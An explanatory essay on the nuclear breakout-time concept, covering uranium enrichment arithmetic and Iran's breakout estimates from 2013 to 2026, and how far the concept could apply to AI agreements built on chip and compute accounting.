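# Where the nuclear breakout-time analogy fails for artificial intelligence

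## What breakout time measures and why it was borrowed for AI

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear bomb. Governments and analysts have used the figure mostly in arguments about Iran. It shaped the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), the 2015 agreement under which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The US government estimated that those limits kept Iran at least a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026) quotes a State Department official who called the concept "a useful metric to help quantify" what the negotiators wanted.

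People who design agreements to limit artificial intelligence have since adopted the idea. They ask how long a party that broke such an agreement would need to reach a dangerous capability, and whether the others would have time to stop it. Whether they can get a usable answer depends on how closely AI development resembles uranium enrichment in the few respects that make the nuclear calculation possible.

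### Enrichment and the separative work unit

Natural uranium is about 99.3% uranium-238 and 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, which a uranium bomb depends on. Operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and feed it into centrifuges, cylinders that spin so fast that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall. One centrifuge separates very little, so engineers link many into a cascade, in which each stage passes slightly richer gas to the next. The cascade produces enriched uranium and a depleted waste called tails. Power reactors typically run on uranium enriched to less than 5% uranium-235, while weapons-grade uranium is typically about 90%.

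Breakout time ends at a threshold set by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. In the 2022 edition of its safeguards glossary, the IAEA defines this threshold, a significant quantity, as the approximate amount of material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. That is 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (enriched to 20% or above), or 8 kg of plutonium. The figures allow for losses in manufacture, so they are not critical masses (the least that will sustain a chain reaction). They are also conventions, and Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute notes that a designer can use somewhat less uranium by compressing it with large amounts of high explosive.

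Kilograms of product are a poor measure of the effort involved. A centrifuge full of one pure isotope spins exactly as it would with a mixture and separates nothing, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Separation Theory* points out, so a fair measure of the machine has to be independent of the gas inside it. Paul Dirac worked out such a measure in 1941. He gave any quantity of uranium a value, equal to its mass times a function of x, the fraction of uranium-235 in it:

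V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

The function is zero for a half-and-half mixture and climbs as the material approaches purity in either isotope. Separative work is the value that leaves the plant minus the value that entered it:

SWU = P·V(p) + W·V(w) − F·V(f)

P, W and F are the masses of product, waste and feed, and p, w and f are their enrichments. V is a pure number, so separative work is in kilograms. One kilogram of separative work is called one separative work unit, or SWU (MIT course notes).

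Take one significant quantity at 90% enrichment, made from natural uranium, with 0.3% uranium-235 left in the waste. The product weighs 25 / 0.9, or 27.8 kg. The uranium-235 going in has to equal the uranium-235 coming out, which fixes the feed:

F = P (p − w) / (f − w) = 27.8 × (0.900 − 0.003) / (0.00711 − 0.003) ≈ 6,060 kg

That leaves about 6,035 kg of waste. V is 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the waste and 4.869 for the feed, so:

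SWU ≈ 49 + 34,828 − 29,517 ≈ 5,360

The enrichment work comes to about 5,400 separative work units (SWU). Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, put the figure at about 5,000 in the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time* (2015). The gap is not a concern, because changing how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste can produce a difference of that size. With 0.4% left in the waste, the work falls to about 4,730 SWU, but the plant uses some 8,000 kg of natural uranium instead of 6,060.

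### From separative work to months

The JCPOA let Iran enrich with 5,060 IR-1s, its first-generation centrifuge. Heinonen reported that these machines had averaged between 0.75 and 1 SWU a year, and Brookings' *Iranian Breakout Timelines in a Comprehensive Deal* uses 1 SWU as a reasonable assumption. At that rate, 5,060 machines would take 12.7 months to produce 5,360 SWU, compared with 17 months at 0.75 SWU a year.

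The first answer is close to the official one-year estimate, partly by luck. The simple division leaves out several factors, some of which would lengthen the result and others shorten it. Published estimates differ mainly in how they handle these factors.

The stock of enriched uranium affects breakout time most, because most of the enrichment work lies in the early stages, where the plant must remove a large mass of uranium-238 to gain a few percentage points. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Seven Problems with John Kerry's Iranian Nuclear Clock* (2015) quotes Frank von Hippel and Alex Glaser, who described low-enriched uranium as "stored enrichment work" for this reason. Henderson used a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin to work through three starting points, with 0.4% uranium-235 left in the waste. The last two columns below scale those results to one significant quantity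 and to the JCPOA's centrifuges at one SWU a year each.

| Enrichment of the feed | SWU per kg of 90% product | SWU for one significant quantity | Months with 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.711% (natural) | 170.4 | about 4,730 | 11.2 |
| 3.67% | 63.3 | about 1,760 | 4.2 |
| 19.75% | 17.7 | about 490 | 1.2 |

The lower rows apply only if the state has enough of the feed each one assumes. The JCPOA let Iran keep 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.67%, which contains about 203 kg of uranium, roughly a quarter of what the second row requires. If Iran used up that stock first and then switched to natural uranium, the ideal breakout time would be a little over nine months.

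Real cascades are less efficient than ideal ones. Albright and Burkhard (2020), in *Iranian Breakout Estimates and Enriched Uranium Stocks*, warn that simple calculations seriously underestimate the time a programme like Iran's would need. They model a four-step process, from natural uranium to 3.5%, then 20%, then 60%, then weapons grade, and correct it with computer simulations and operating data. They sometimes add a few weeks of set-up time without enrichment. Two estimates from the time of the negotiations show how large the correction can be. Heinonen calculated that 6,500 IR-1s and 500 kg of low-enriched gas would give Iran a bomb's worth in seven to eight months. Albright's institute estimated a year for 6,000 machines and the same stock. The small difference in centrifuge numbers cannot explain a gap of four or five months, so most of it probably comes from how the two estimates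 treated inefficiency.

Breakout estimates also depend on the machines in storage. The JCPOA had Iran take most of its centrifuges out of service without destroying them, and a state that was breaking out would presumably reinstall them. Albright and Burkhard estimate a breakout time of 12.4 months for January 2016, when the agreement took effect, if Iran reinstalled only IR-1s, as the US Department of Energy assumed. If Iran also reinstalled its thousand stored IR-2m machines, a more powerful type, the estimate drops to seven or eight months. The equipment is the same in both cases, so the gap comes from different guesses about what Iranian engineers would do first.

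Analysts also disagree about how much material a first bomb takes. Albright and Burkhard count 25 kg of weapons-grade uranium, about a tenth less than the 27.8 kg in the example above, which contains 25 kg of uranium-235. The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* (2020) suggests that a state building its first weapon would need at least a full significant quantity, because it would waste some in manufacture. The Foreign Policy Research Institute distinguishes nominal breakout time, for one significant quantity, from effective breakout time, for enough material to be reasonably sure of a working weapon. A state with enough for only one bomb has to choose between testing it, which leaves it without a deterrent, and trusting an untested design. On that view, even enough material for three bombs would be risky.

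All these estimates end when the gas is ready. The state must still turn it into metal, shape the core, build the explosive system around it and fit the result to a missile. When the JCPOA talks ended, American intelligence estimated that this work would take about a year, though Iran could have done some of it during enrichment. The estimates leave this work out because inspectors may not see it. Albright and Burkhard expect it to happen at secret sites, perhaps unnoticed until a test. Breakout time therefore covers producing the material, which is the last stage at which outsiders can count on a warning and also the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon.

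### The rule that gives the number its use

A breakout time of twelve months is neither long nor short by itself. What makes it useful is a comparison:

breakout time > time to detect the violation + time to respond to it

American officials chose a year because they judged it long enough to organise a diplomatic or military response. Heinonen estimated that if Iran didn't try to hide its work, inspectors would notice within about two weeks, and the IAEA's board would need another week or two to take formal action. If Iran did hide its work, the evidence would come largely from environmental samples, which are traces of uranium that inspectors collect on site. The first results would take at least two months, and a second round of sampling, along with Iran's explanations, would take at least another month. Heinonen thought this would leave only three or four months to act. The National Interest's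 *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* argued on similar grounds that even a year would probably not cover both detection and response.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute objects to valuing response time so highly. It argues that bombing enrichment plants takes weeks, so the extra months are useful only for diplomacy, which is unlikely to stop a government that has already begun rushing to build a bomb. A shorter breakout time might even deter better, by leaving a quick military response as the only option. This is a disagreement about how states behave under threat, and more precise enrichment calculations won't settle it. Both sides can still use the inequality to see what the extra months would have to achieve.

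The IAEA had built a version of the comparison into its inspections long before the JCPOA. For each kind of material, it estimates a conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a bomb. The estimates are deliberately pessimistic and assume that the necessary plants already exist, the state has tested the processes, and the non-nuclear parts of the weapon are finished. In the 2001 edition of its glossary, the IAEA says inspectors should detect a diversion within roughly the conversion time, and it uses that deadline to set goals for how often they must check.

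| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | one month |
| The same, as oxide or other unirradiated compounds | same | 1–3 weeks | one month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | same | 1–3 months | three months |
| Uranium below 20%, including natural uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 | 3–12 months | one year |

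These goals are looser than the inequality requires. A state with a significant quantity of weapons-usable metal could finish its components in ten days, nearly three weeks before a monthly check. Even where the two times match, detection just as the last component is finished leaves no time to respond. The JCPOA dealt with this by keeping Iran in the bottom row, with a small stock of low-enriched uranium and a limited number of machines to enrich it further. The long conversion time of this material allowed time for a response.

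### Breakout and sneak-out

The breakout scenario described so far involves plants that inspectors already know about. A state could instead build a secret plant, which analysts call sneak-out. The Arms Control Association's *Understanding Breakout Calculations* reports that American intelligence considered this the more likely route for Iran. The Congressional Research Service points out that the one-year estimate did not cover sneak-out because the estimate assumed production at declared facilities.

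Heinonen describes two secret routes. In one, the state hides the complete chain, from mine to centrifuge. In the other, it produces low-enriched gas openly and carries it to a small undeclared plant for the final steps. For a case like the second, Albright and Burkhard estimate that a covert plant with 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges and enough low-enriched feed would need about 3.1 months. Heinonen also warns of creep-out, in which a state lets its permitted stock drift above the limit and argues about each small excess.

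Production time is as easy to calculate for a secret plant as for a known one, if one guesses at the machines inside, but detection time is harder to bound. Inspectors visit declared sites on a schedule, which limits how long a violation there can go unnoticed. No such limit exists for an undeclared plant, which may run for a long time before anyone detects it. Limits on declared equipment therefore do little against sneak-out unless inspectors can also track uranium and centrifuge parts from their source and notice when some go missing.

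### The version for AI

Developers train an AI model by running it on large amounts of data and adjusting its weights, the numbers inside it, until it performs better. The finished weights are a file. Training requires compute, which *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes as the chips, data centres and electricity that a laboratory runs. A laboratory can use the same chips to train a stronger model, serve customers or do safety research. Engineers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations it uses. A capability threshold is a level of ability that a developer, law or agreement treats as dangerous, such as being able to guide someone through making a biological weapon.

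For AI, breakout time is the time a violator would need to get from the most capable AI that an agreement permits to a specified dangerous capability. *AI Breakout Time* (2026), an essay that takes the JCPOA as its model, proposes setting the permitted level far enough below the dangerous one that even a skilled and well-funded team would need longer to reach it than the other parties would need to catch them. Negotiators could then trade one limit against another, as the JCPOA's did with uranium stock and centrifuges. In the essay's example, a pause with a stronger permitted model and a given cap on chips might leave the same breakout time as one with a weaker model and twice the chips. Gan, an economist modelling a pause between two rival powers, defines the response window as the time a rival would need to catch up minus the delay in acting.

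*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that an agreement relying on verification alone becomes unstable if governments believe that a short, large-scale violation could do catastrophic damage or bring a decisive advantage before anyone could respond. A breakout estimate could address that fear by giving the number of months a violation would take and showing negotiators which limits would lengthen that time. This works only if four conditions that roughly hold for uranium also hold for AI.

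1. The endpoint is fixed. Experts can quarrel over whether a bomb takes 20 kg or 30 kg, but the answer will be the same next year. A capability threshold would have to stay put in the same way, and different testers would have to agree on when a model had crossed it.

2. The rate is known. Inspectors had more than a decade of data on the IR-1, and the United States reportedly kept a cascade of its own to test its assumptions. One kilogram of enriched uranium also does nothing to speed up the next. *AI Breakout Time* concedes that AI is different here, because existing models help researchers to build their successors, and asks for a wider margin on that account.

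3. The scarce input comes in units that inspectors can count. For a bomb these are centrifuges and kilograms of uranium. For AI the candidate is the specialised chip, and Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, lists verified accounting of chips among the real similarities between the two cases.

4. The parties can remove the stock. Once low-enriched uranium has left the country, the state has to do the separative work again, and the months come back. The nearest thing to that stock in AI is the weights of the strongest models, and deleting them would have to cost a violator the time and compute that went into training them.

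## What the Iranian record shows about breakout estimates

Breakout time worked best as a measure in the years just after January 2016, when Iran was complying with the JCPOA, inspectors had wide access and governments could quote a figure of one year. Proposals for AI borrow the measure from this period. Outside those years, Iran's breakout time was much shorter and experts disagreed about its length. Since June 2025, inspectors have lacked the information to calculate it. An AI version should be compared with this whole record.

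### Estimates from 2013 to 2025

The first three rows below come from the Arms Control Association, the fourth from Albright and Burkhard's *Iranian Breakout Timeline Now at Zero* (2022), and the last from Lincy and Milhollin's *Iran's Nuclear Timetable* (2025).

| Date | Machines and material | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| Before the 2013 interim deal | over 10,000 IR-1s; about 200 kg of gas at 20%, and low-enriched gas for about six bombs | 2–3 months |
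| Under the JCPOA | 5,060 IR-1s; 300 kg of gas at 3.67% | about 12 months |
| June 2020 | over 6,100 IR-1s and several hundred newer machines; 1,088 kg of uranium at 2–4.5% | 3–6 months |
| June 2022 | 43.1 kg of uranium at 60%, and larger stocks at lower levels | zero |
| May 2025 | 408.6 kg of uranium at 60%; plants able to do about 130 SWU a day | about a week, for five bombs |

Under the interim deal, Iran stopped enriching to 20% and diluted or converted its 20% gas. The JCPOA's limits then raised the estimate to a year, and it stayed there as long as Iran complied. Dan Coats, then the US director of national intelligence, gave a similar assessment in January 2019, eight months after President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement.

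Iran began exceeding the limits one at a time in mid-2019. Lincy and Milhollin date the main steps: enrichment to 4.5% in July 2019, a stockpile above the cap in August, enrichment to 20% in January 2021 and to 60% that April. Iranian officials told the IAEA about the early breaches in advance, according to the Arms Control Association, so outside analysts could update their breakout estimates each time Iran exceeded a limit.

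The breakout estimate of zero in June 2022 partly reflects a change of definition. Iran's 43.1 kg of uranium enriched to 60% contained just under 26 kg of uranium-235, slightly more than one significant quantity, but Iran had no weapons-grade uranium. Albright and Burkhard got zero by treating 60% material as good enough for a crude explosive. They thought Iran would need a few more weeks to enrich it to 90%, which would be its breakout time by the usual definition.

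Lincy and Milhollin had to change the question in another way. They estimated the time for five bombs, because by 2025 the time for one was too short to be informative. Five was the number of warheads Iran had set as its goal when it began weapons work decades earlier. Each bomb's worth of 60% uranium needed only about 96 SWU of further enrichment, which the plants at Natanz and Fordow could do in less than a day. The result is a theoretical minimum that assumes every machine runs continuously and nothing goes wrong.

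### After the strikes

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the twelve-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged the country's three known working enrichment plants. Israel and the United States attacked again on 28 February 2026, aiming mainly at conventional forces.

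Before the first strikes, American intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months. Afterwards they raised the estimate to nine months to a year, and two months of renewed war did not change it, according to the Miami Herald's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (May 2026). The new estimate resembles the JCPOA's one year, but it includes the time needed to build the weapon, while the JCPOA's figure covered only producing the uranium.

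The stockpile is now the largest unknown. In its *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), dated 4 June, the IAEA estimated that Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60% when the bombing began, of which inspectors had verified all but 8 kg. The IAEA said it could not give any information on the stockpile's current size, composition or whereabouts. It believed that some of the uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, where satellite images had shown regular traffic around the entrance. It also could not say how many centrifuges Iran had, because in February 2021 it lost access to the workshops that make them.

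On 13 November, the IAEA still could not verify Iran's 60% enriched uranium (Liechtenstein 2026, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*). Inspectors had not checked it for seventeen months, although IAEA guidelines call for monthly checks. The agency also did not know the exact location of another enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared the day before the bombing began, or whether it held nuclear material (Reuters 2026, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*). At a board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany pressed Iran to readmit inspectors (Murphy 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*). Iran maintained that talks on monitoring could not proceed under the threat of attack.

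Iran Watch, a website that follows Iran's weapons programmes, calculated how these gaps affect an estimate of the time a secret plant would take to fuel five bombs. It did this for several plant sizes and three starting materials. The times exclude building the plant and installing the machines.

| Starting material | Work for five bombs | Time with 3,132 centrifuges | Time with 1,044 centrifuges |
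|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium at up to 60% | 560 SWU | 15 days | 45 days |
| Uranium at up to 5% | 5,987 SWU | 5 months | 1 year 3½ months |
| Natural uranium | 19,464 SWU | 1 year 4 months | 4 years 2½ months |

The longest estimate of Iran's breakout time is about a hundred times the shortest, although the physics is the same throughout. The estimates depend on how much enriched uranium Iran can still reach and how many working centrifuges it has, and inspectors used to be able to check much of this in person. The strikes probably lengthened the time Iran would need for a bomb, but they also ended the inspections that made estimates reliable. The rule that compares breakout time with response time doesn't account for this loss of information. A government that plans to use force to uphold an agreement should expect to know less afterwards about the violator's breakout time.

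### Why most of the work comes early

Enrichment levels are a misleading measure of a state's progress towards weapons-grade uranium. Enriching uranium to 60% takes almost all of the work needed to reach 90%, even though 60 is only two-thirds of 90.

Most of the uranium-238 has been removed by the time uranium reaches 20% enrichment. Natural uranium containing one kilogram of uranium-235 weighs about 141 kg. Uranium containing the same kilogram weighs 5 kg at 20% enrichment and 1.1 kg at 90%. Ignoring uranium-235 lost in the waste, the plant removes about 136 kg of uranium-238 to reach 20% and less than 4 kg more to reach weapons grade. The enrichment work is not exactly proportional to the mass removed, but it follows the same pattern. The Arms Control Association estimates that about nine-tenths of the effort to reach weapons grade is complete at 20%. On Iran Watch's figures, about 97%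 is complete for the uranium in Iran's 60% stock.

Limits on centrifuges lose most of their effect once a state has a stock of highly enriched uranium. Halving the number of machines in the secret plant Iran Watch describes, from 3,132 to 1,566, would add sixteen months to the time needed to fuel five bombs from natural uranium, but only two weeks if the plant started from 60% enriched uranium. A single cascade of 174 IR-6s, Iran's most powerful machine in large-scale use, could in theory finish enriching one bomb's worth in about five weeks. Lincy and Milhollin assume one square metre per machine, so the cascade would fit on a tennis court.

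The second round of bombing left the American estimate unchanged partly because damaging more buildings adds little delay if the uranium enriched to 60% survives. The Miami Herald report suggests that a much longer delay may require removing or destroying that uranium.

### How much uranium a bomb takes

Some bomb designs need much less than the IAEA's 25 kg. The Wisconsin Project, an American research group that tracks the spread of nuclear weapons, assumed in 2015 that Iran would use 16 kg of weapons-grade uranium in each finished core. A design with a core of that size has circulated on the nuclear black market, and Iran has had access to it. Some experts think builders of medium skill could make a bomb with 7 kg if they accepted a yield slightly below the Hiroshima bomb's.

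These choices change the estimate a great deal. The Wisconsin Project calculated that the JCPOA's 5,060 IR-1s would take twelve months to produce enough material for a bomb from natural uranium, assuming a 16 kg core, the loss of a fifth of the material in manufacture, and 0.79 SWU a year from each machine. In proportion, a 7 kg core would take a little over five months, and a full significant quantity almost seventeen. The twelve-month result matches the official estimate, but this is weak confirmation, since assuming a larger bomb and better centrifuges also gives about a year.

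The uranium purity a bomb requires is also debatable. Lincy and Milhollin note that Iran could use uranium enriched to 60% directly in a gun-type bomb, the simpler design used at Hiroshima. It would be larger and heavier than an implosion bomb, but Iran would not need to test it. They thought Iran was unlikely to choose this design because enriching to 90% had become so quick.

Crisis Group's *Missing the point on Iran's nuclear breakout time* (2015) argues that breakout time is "estimated rather than calculated". Even the governments negotiating with Iran got different answers from the same numbers, because they disagreed about how efficient the centrifuges were on average and how long Iran would need to convert uranium chemically, rearrange its cascades and recycle waste. Most estimates also left out breakdowns like those that had troubled the programme for a decade. The gap of four or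 five months between Heinonen's and Albright's figures, for almost the same machines and stock, was therefore fairly ordinary.

Crisis Group also points out that a tested deterrent would take at least two bombs' worth of uranium, which would double the breakout time, and that a small arsenal would take several times as long. The Arms Control Association adds that a longer effort gives others more chance to detect and stop it. This was a good objection when Iran's stock was small, but it weakened as the stock grew. In 2022 Albright and Burkhard estimated that Iran could have enough for a second bomb within a month, a third in six weeks and a fifth in six months. By 2025, five bombs' worth would have taken about a week.

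### How long it takes to build the weapon

Estimates of how long Iran would need to build a weapon once it had the enriched gas vary even more than estimates of the enrichment time. In 2015 Crisis Group estimated 6 to 18 months. According to the Arms Control Association, an Israeli assessment leaked in 2020 estimated six months for the uranium and about two years for a finished bomb. In 2022 Albright and Burkhard expected a crude weapon within six months and one mounted on a missile in a year or two.

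Part of the disagreement is about when to start counting. In January 2025 an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* used the history of China's first bomb to argue that Iran might need only three to five weeks to build one after it had the weapons-grade uranium. Albright and Burkhard (2025), in *Response to Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article*, objected that this would be possible only if every other part of the bomb were already waiting. They also noted that China had extensive Russian help and could work without interruption. They estimated that Iran would need about six months from the decision to build. They thought that even if Iran first worked in secret for four months on the other parts, it would need at least twice as long as the article allowed once it had the uranium. Both sides accepted that much of the work could be done before or during enrichment. They differed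 mainly over how much of it Iran had already done, which outsiders had little means of checking.

The omission mattered less in 2003, when, according to Albright and Burkhard, the lack of weapons-grade uranium was Iran's biggest obstacle and would have taken at least a few more years to overcome. By 2025 enrichment would have taken only days, and the American estimate for a whole bomb was three to six months. Building the weapon therefore accounted for nearly all of the time, but breakout time still measured only enrichment. Israel's killing of leading Iranian scientists has since made the time needed to build a weapon even harder to estimate.

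### Capability and intention

A short breakout time did not lead Iran to rush to build a bomb. Crisis Group noted in 2015 that Iran's nominal breakout time had been below six months for four years without Iran attempting to build one. When breakout time fell again in 2019 and 2020, the Arms Control Association interpreted Iran's breaches of the nuclear deal as pressure for sanctions relief, since Iran announced them and could reverse them. Lincy and Milhollin say that no country has ever diverted material from inspected sites and rushed to build a weapon. States that wanted a bomb have usually worked in secret, and Iran built Natanz and Fordow covertly before Western intelligence exposed them.

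The estimates may have influenced Iran's opponents more. The Arms Control Association warned in 2020 that a focus on breakout could be used to justify military action, because it suggests that others must stop a state before it has enough material for one bomb. Israel and the United States defended the 2025 strikes by saying that Iran was getting too close to being able to make a weapon. The IAEA said at the time that it had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme. Both statements could be true, because a state can be close to having the ability to make a weapon without running a programme to build one. Breakout estimates measure only that ability, but governments also have to judge what the state is doing.

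### Limits with an expiry date

The JCPOA's twelve-month breakout time would have shrunk even if everyone had kept to the agreement. The limit of 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges lasted ten years, while the caps on enrichment level and uranium stockpile lasted fifteen. The Wisconsin Project noted in 2015 that breakout time would fall after the tenth year, as the restrictions on newer centrifuges eased.

Lincy and Milhollin estimate that 3,000 IR-2m centrifuges would need four months to produce enough enriched uranium for one bomb, starting from natural uranium, and that 3,000 IR-6s would need about two and a half. They assume a 16 kg core, as the Wisconsin Project does in its twelve-month estimate, so the figures are comparable. A plant with two-fifths fewer machines than the JCPOA allowed could therefore have cut the time by two-thirds or more. How quickly the time fell would have depended on how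 many of the newer machines Iran installed.

Supporters and critics of the agreement both used the twelve-month figure, but they disagreed about how valuable a year of breakout time was if it was only temporary. Albright and Burkhard also argued that Iran could rapidly rebuild whatever it took apart, as it had done since 2018. Their point applies to permanent limits too, because a state can abandon them and its engineers keep what they have learned.

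### The case for the measure

Despite these faults, breakout time gave negotiators a way to compare concessions. The Wisconsin Project's 2015 estimates of the number of months needed for one bomb show how.

| IR-1 centrifuges | Starting from low-enriched uranium | Starting from natural uranium |
|---|---|---|
| 9,000 (running in October 2015) | 1.6 | 6.8 |
| 6,104 (installed under the JCPOA) | 2.4 | 10 |
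| 5,060 (operating under the JCPOA) | 2.9 | 12 |

Cutting the number of centrifuges from 9,000 to 5,060 while Iran kept a large stock of enriched uranium would have added less than six weeks to the breakout time. Removing the stock and leaving all the centrifuges would have added more than five months, and doing both added more than ten. The stock therefore mattered more, and each limit added more time when combined with the other. According to Crisis Group, members of Congress paid disproportionate attention to the number of centrifuges.

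Such comparisons are more reliable than the individual numbers. Assuming a smaller bomb or a less efficient centrifuge changes every entry in a column by the same proportion, so analysts who disagree about the number of months can still agree on which concession is worth more. Despite its criticism, the Arms Control Association called the limits on breakout time a critical component and benefit of the JCPOA. It wanted governments to combine them with inspections and with diplomacy that addressed Iran's reasons for wanting a bomb.

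### Which weaknesses are general

Several objections to AI breakout time apply equally to uranium, including that any dangerous level of capability would be a convention and that experts would disagree about how long a violator needs to reach it. The JCPOA functioned with a conventional figure of 25 kg for one bomb, even though the amounts analysts considered plausible implied breakout times of five to seventeen months. Disagreement on that scale is not enough to rule out the idea for AI.

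An AI estimate that ended when a dangerous model finished training would have the same gaps as the nuclear one. It would leave out the later steps and whether anyone intended to use the model. It would also provide little information about secret projects, which were the greater worry in Iran too.

Permitted activity can bring a party close to breakout under nuclear agreements as well as AI ones. A state allowed to hold uranium enriched to 20% has little enrichment work left to reach weapons grade, and a developer allowed to keep a model just short of the dangerous level might be in a similar position. The remedy is to set the permitted level lower, as the JCPOA did. Expiry and withdrawal are also risks of agreements in general, but a pause on AI could lose response time for technical reasons while it was still in force.

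Dependence on access is the most serious of the shared weaknesses. Once inspectors were shut out, estimates for Iran ranged from two weeks to more than four years, even though uranium and centrifuges are physical objects that inspectors know how to count. The possibility that a government could hide chips or data centres therefore counts against the analogy only if these are harder to find or track than centrifuges.

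A fairer test is to imagine an AI agreement like the JCPOA in 2016, with inspectors on site, an agreed threshold and parties that are complying. For Iran, analysts could then rely on the endpoint, the output of each centrifuge and the effect of removing the enriched uranium stock. If an AI estimate would fail even under those conditions, the analogy itself is flawed.

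## Comparative studies: can AI chips play the part of uranium?

An AI agreement modelled on the JCPOA would need something physical for inspectors to count, and in most proposals that is the specialised chip. Scholars who have compared chips with nuclear material agree on most of the facts but disagree about how much of the nuclear system would carry over to AI, partly because they use the comparison for different purposes.

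### What the comparison is for

Analysts have compared AI to at least fifty other things, but according to *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), the nuclear comparison has prevailed. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it to draw lessons for AI. Hatz searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for work in English, then followed up the references. Each included work had to be mainly about AI risks or governance, engage with a nuclear case or theory, and make recommendations. The works cover early attempts to control a new technology, rivalry between powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules.

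Comparative studies of AI and nuclear technology list broad similarities. Both technologies came out of scientific breakthroughs, have civilian and military uses, matter strategically and could do harm on a global scale. The differences are more specific. AI is software, it changes faster, and private companies lead its development, whereas governments led early nuclear work. Inspectors would find AI harder to monitor, and no event like Hiroshima has produced agreement about its danger.

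Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even if the two technologies are not closely alike, partly because writers can learn from the differences. They have drawn on it for a vocabulary of deterrence and arms races, and it has made ambitious proposals respectable to discuss. They have also learned to avoid plans that failed, such as the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, which the Soviet Union rejected as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The selection of papers probably favours Hatz's conclusion, since people who think the comparison worthless seldom write papers drawing lessons from it.

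Breakout time depends more on the comparison than these uses do. The idea of checking whether others would have time to respond carries over easily, but a figure in months will be wrong if chips differ from centrifuges in ways that affect the calculation. Hatz acknowledges that transferring a policy directly requires a closer similarity than the looser uses do.

The analogy also depends on which part of nuclear policy a writer has in mind. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda and McKeon, 2026) observes that writers on AI often move freely between IAEA inspections and arms control. IAEA inspectors check that civilian programmes stay civilian, whereas arms control treaties let rivals check each other's compliance with limits on weapons they already have. Breakout time belongs to the IAEA's kind of work, but a pause agreed between the United States and China would look more like arms control, because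 both would start with large numbers of chips and strong models. *The Coalition* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence, points out a similar mismatch. Non-proliferation keeps dangerous technology from newcomers, while a halt would bind the leading powers as well. A halt would still borrow export controls and the monitoring of chips.

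### The case against

AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), by Lauren Kahn and Michael Horowitz, makes the broadest case against the nuclear analogy. Kahn and Horowitz argue that AI is a general-purpose technology, whereas the most important use of nuclear technology is in weapons, and nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. They also argue that AI has no input that its holders can keep from others. They describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get. Enriched uranium and plutonium meet that condition, but Kahn and Horowitz think chips don't, because smugglers move them, competitors will learn to make them, and better algorithms reduce the need for them. Their remaining objection, that AI's strategic value is continuous, concerns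 the choice of a threshold.

Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, accept that a bomb and a large language model both depend on finite physical inputs, and that few actors have enough chips to build the most advanced models. They estimate that the United States and China have more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But they see no equivalent in AI of the line between civilian and military nuclear work, and they think the industry is too dispersed for governments to control. In 2023, companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

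Afina and Lewis (2023) conclude in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* that IAEA-style safeguards would not work for AI. Nuclear weapons require special materials that leave traces inspectors can measure, whereas AI is essentially software.

Much of this is an argument against trying to control AI in general, which is a far larger task than estimating a breakout time. A breakout estimate covers only one activity, developing a model beyond an agreed limit. Afina and Lewis accept that training can require heavy investment and supercomputers. AI's generality and its spread through the economy affect the estimate only if they make those computers harder to count, find or restrict.

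### The case for a partial transfer

Sastry and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that compute is easier to govern than the data, algorithms and talent that also go into AI. Regulators can detect large installations, deny people access to chips, measure how much computing the chips do, and deal with a small number of suppliers.

Comparative studies also match the parts of AI to the parts of enrichment. A chip does the processing, so it corresponds to a centrifuge, and a data centre corresponds to an enrichment plant. Data corresponds to the uranium fed into the plant, and a trained model corresponds to the enriched product. Chips therefore do not correspond to uranium, although loose versions of the analogy often treat them as if they did.

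With the roles assigned this way, the breakout calculation has the same form. FLOP would replace separative work and chips would replace centrifuges, so analysts would divide the FLOP needed for a training run by the number of chips times the FLOP each performs in a month. The denominator is easier to estimate, since manufacturers publish a chip's speed and an inspector can test it. Sastry and colleagues defend the analogy only as far as this kind of accounting, and they list several of its physical limits.

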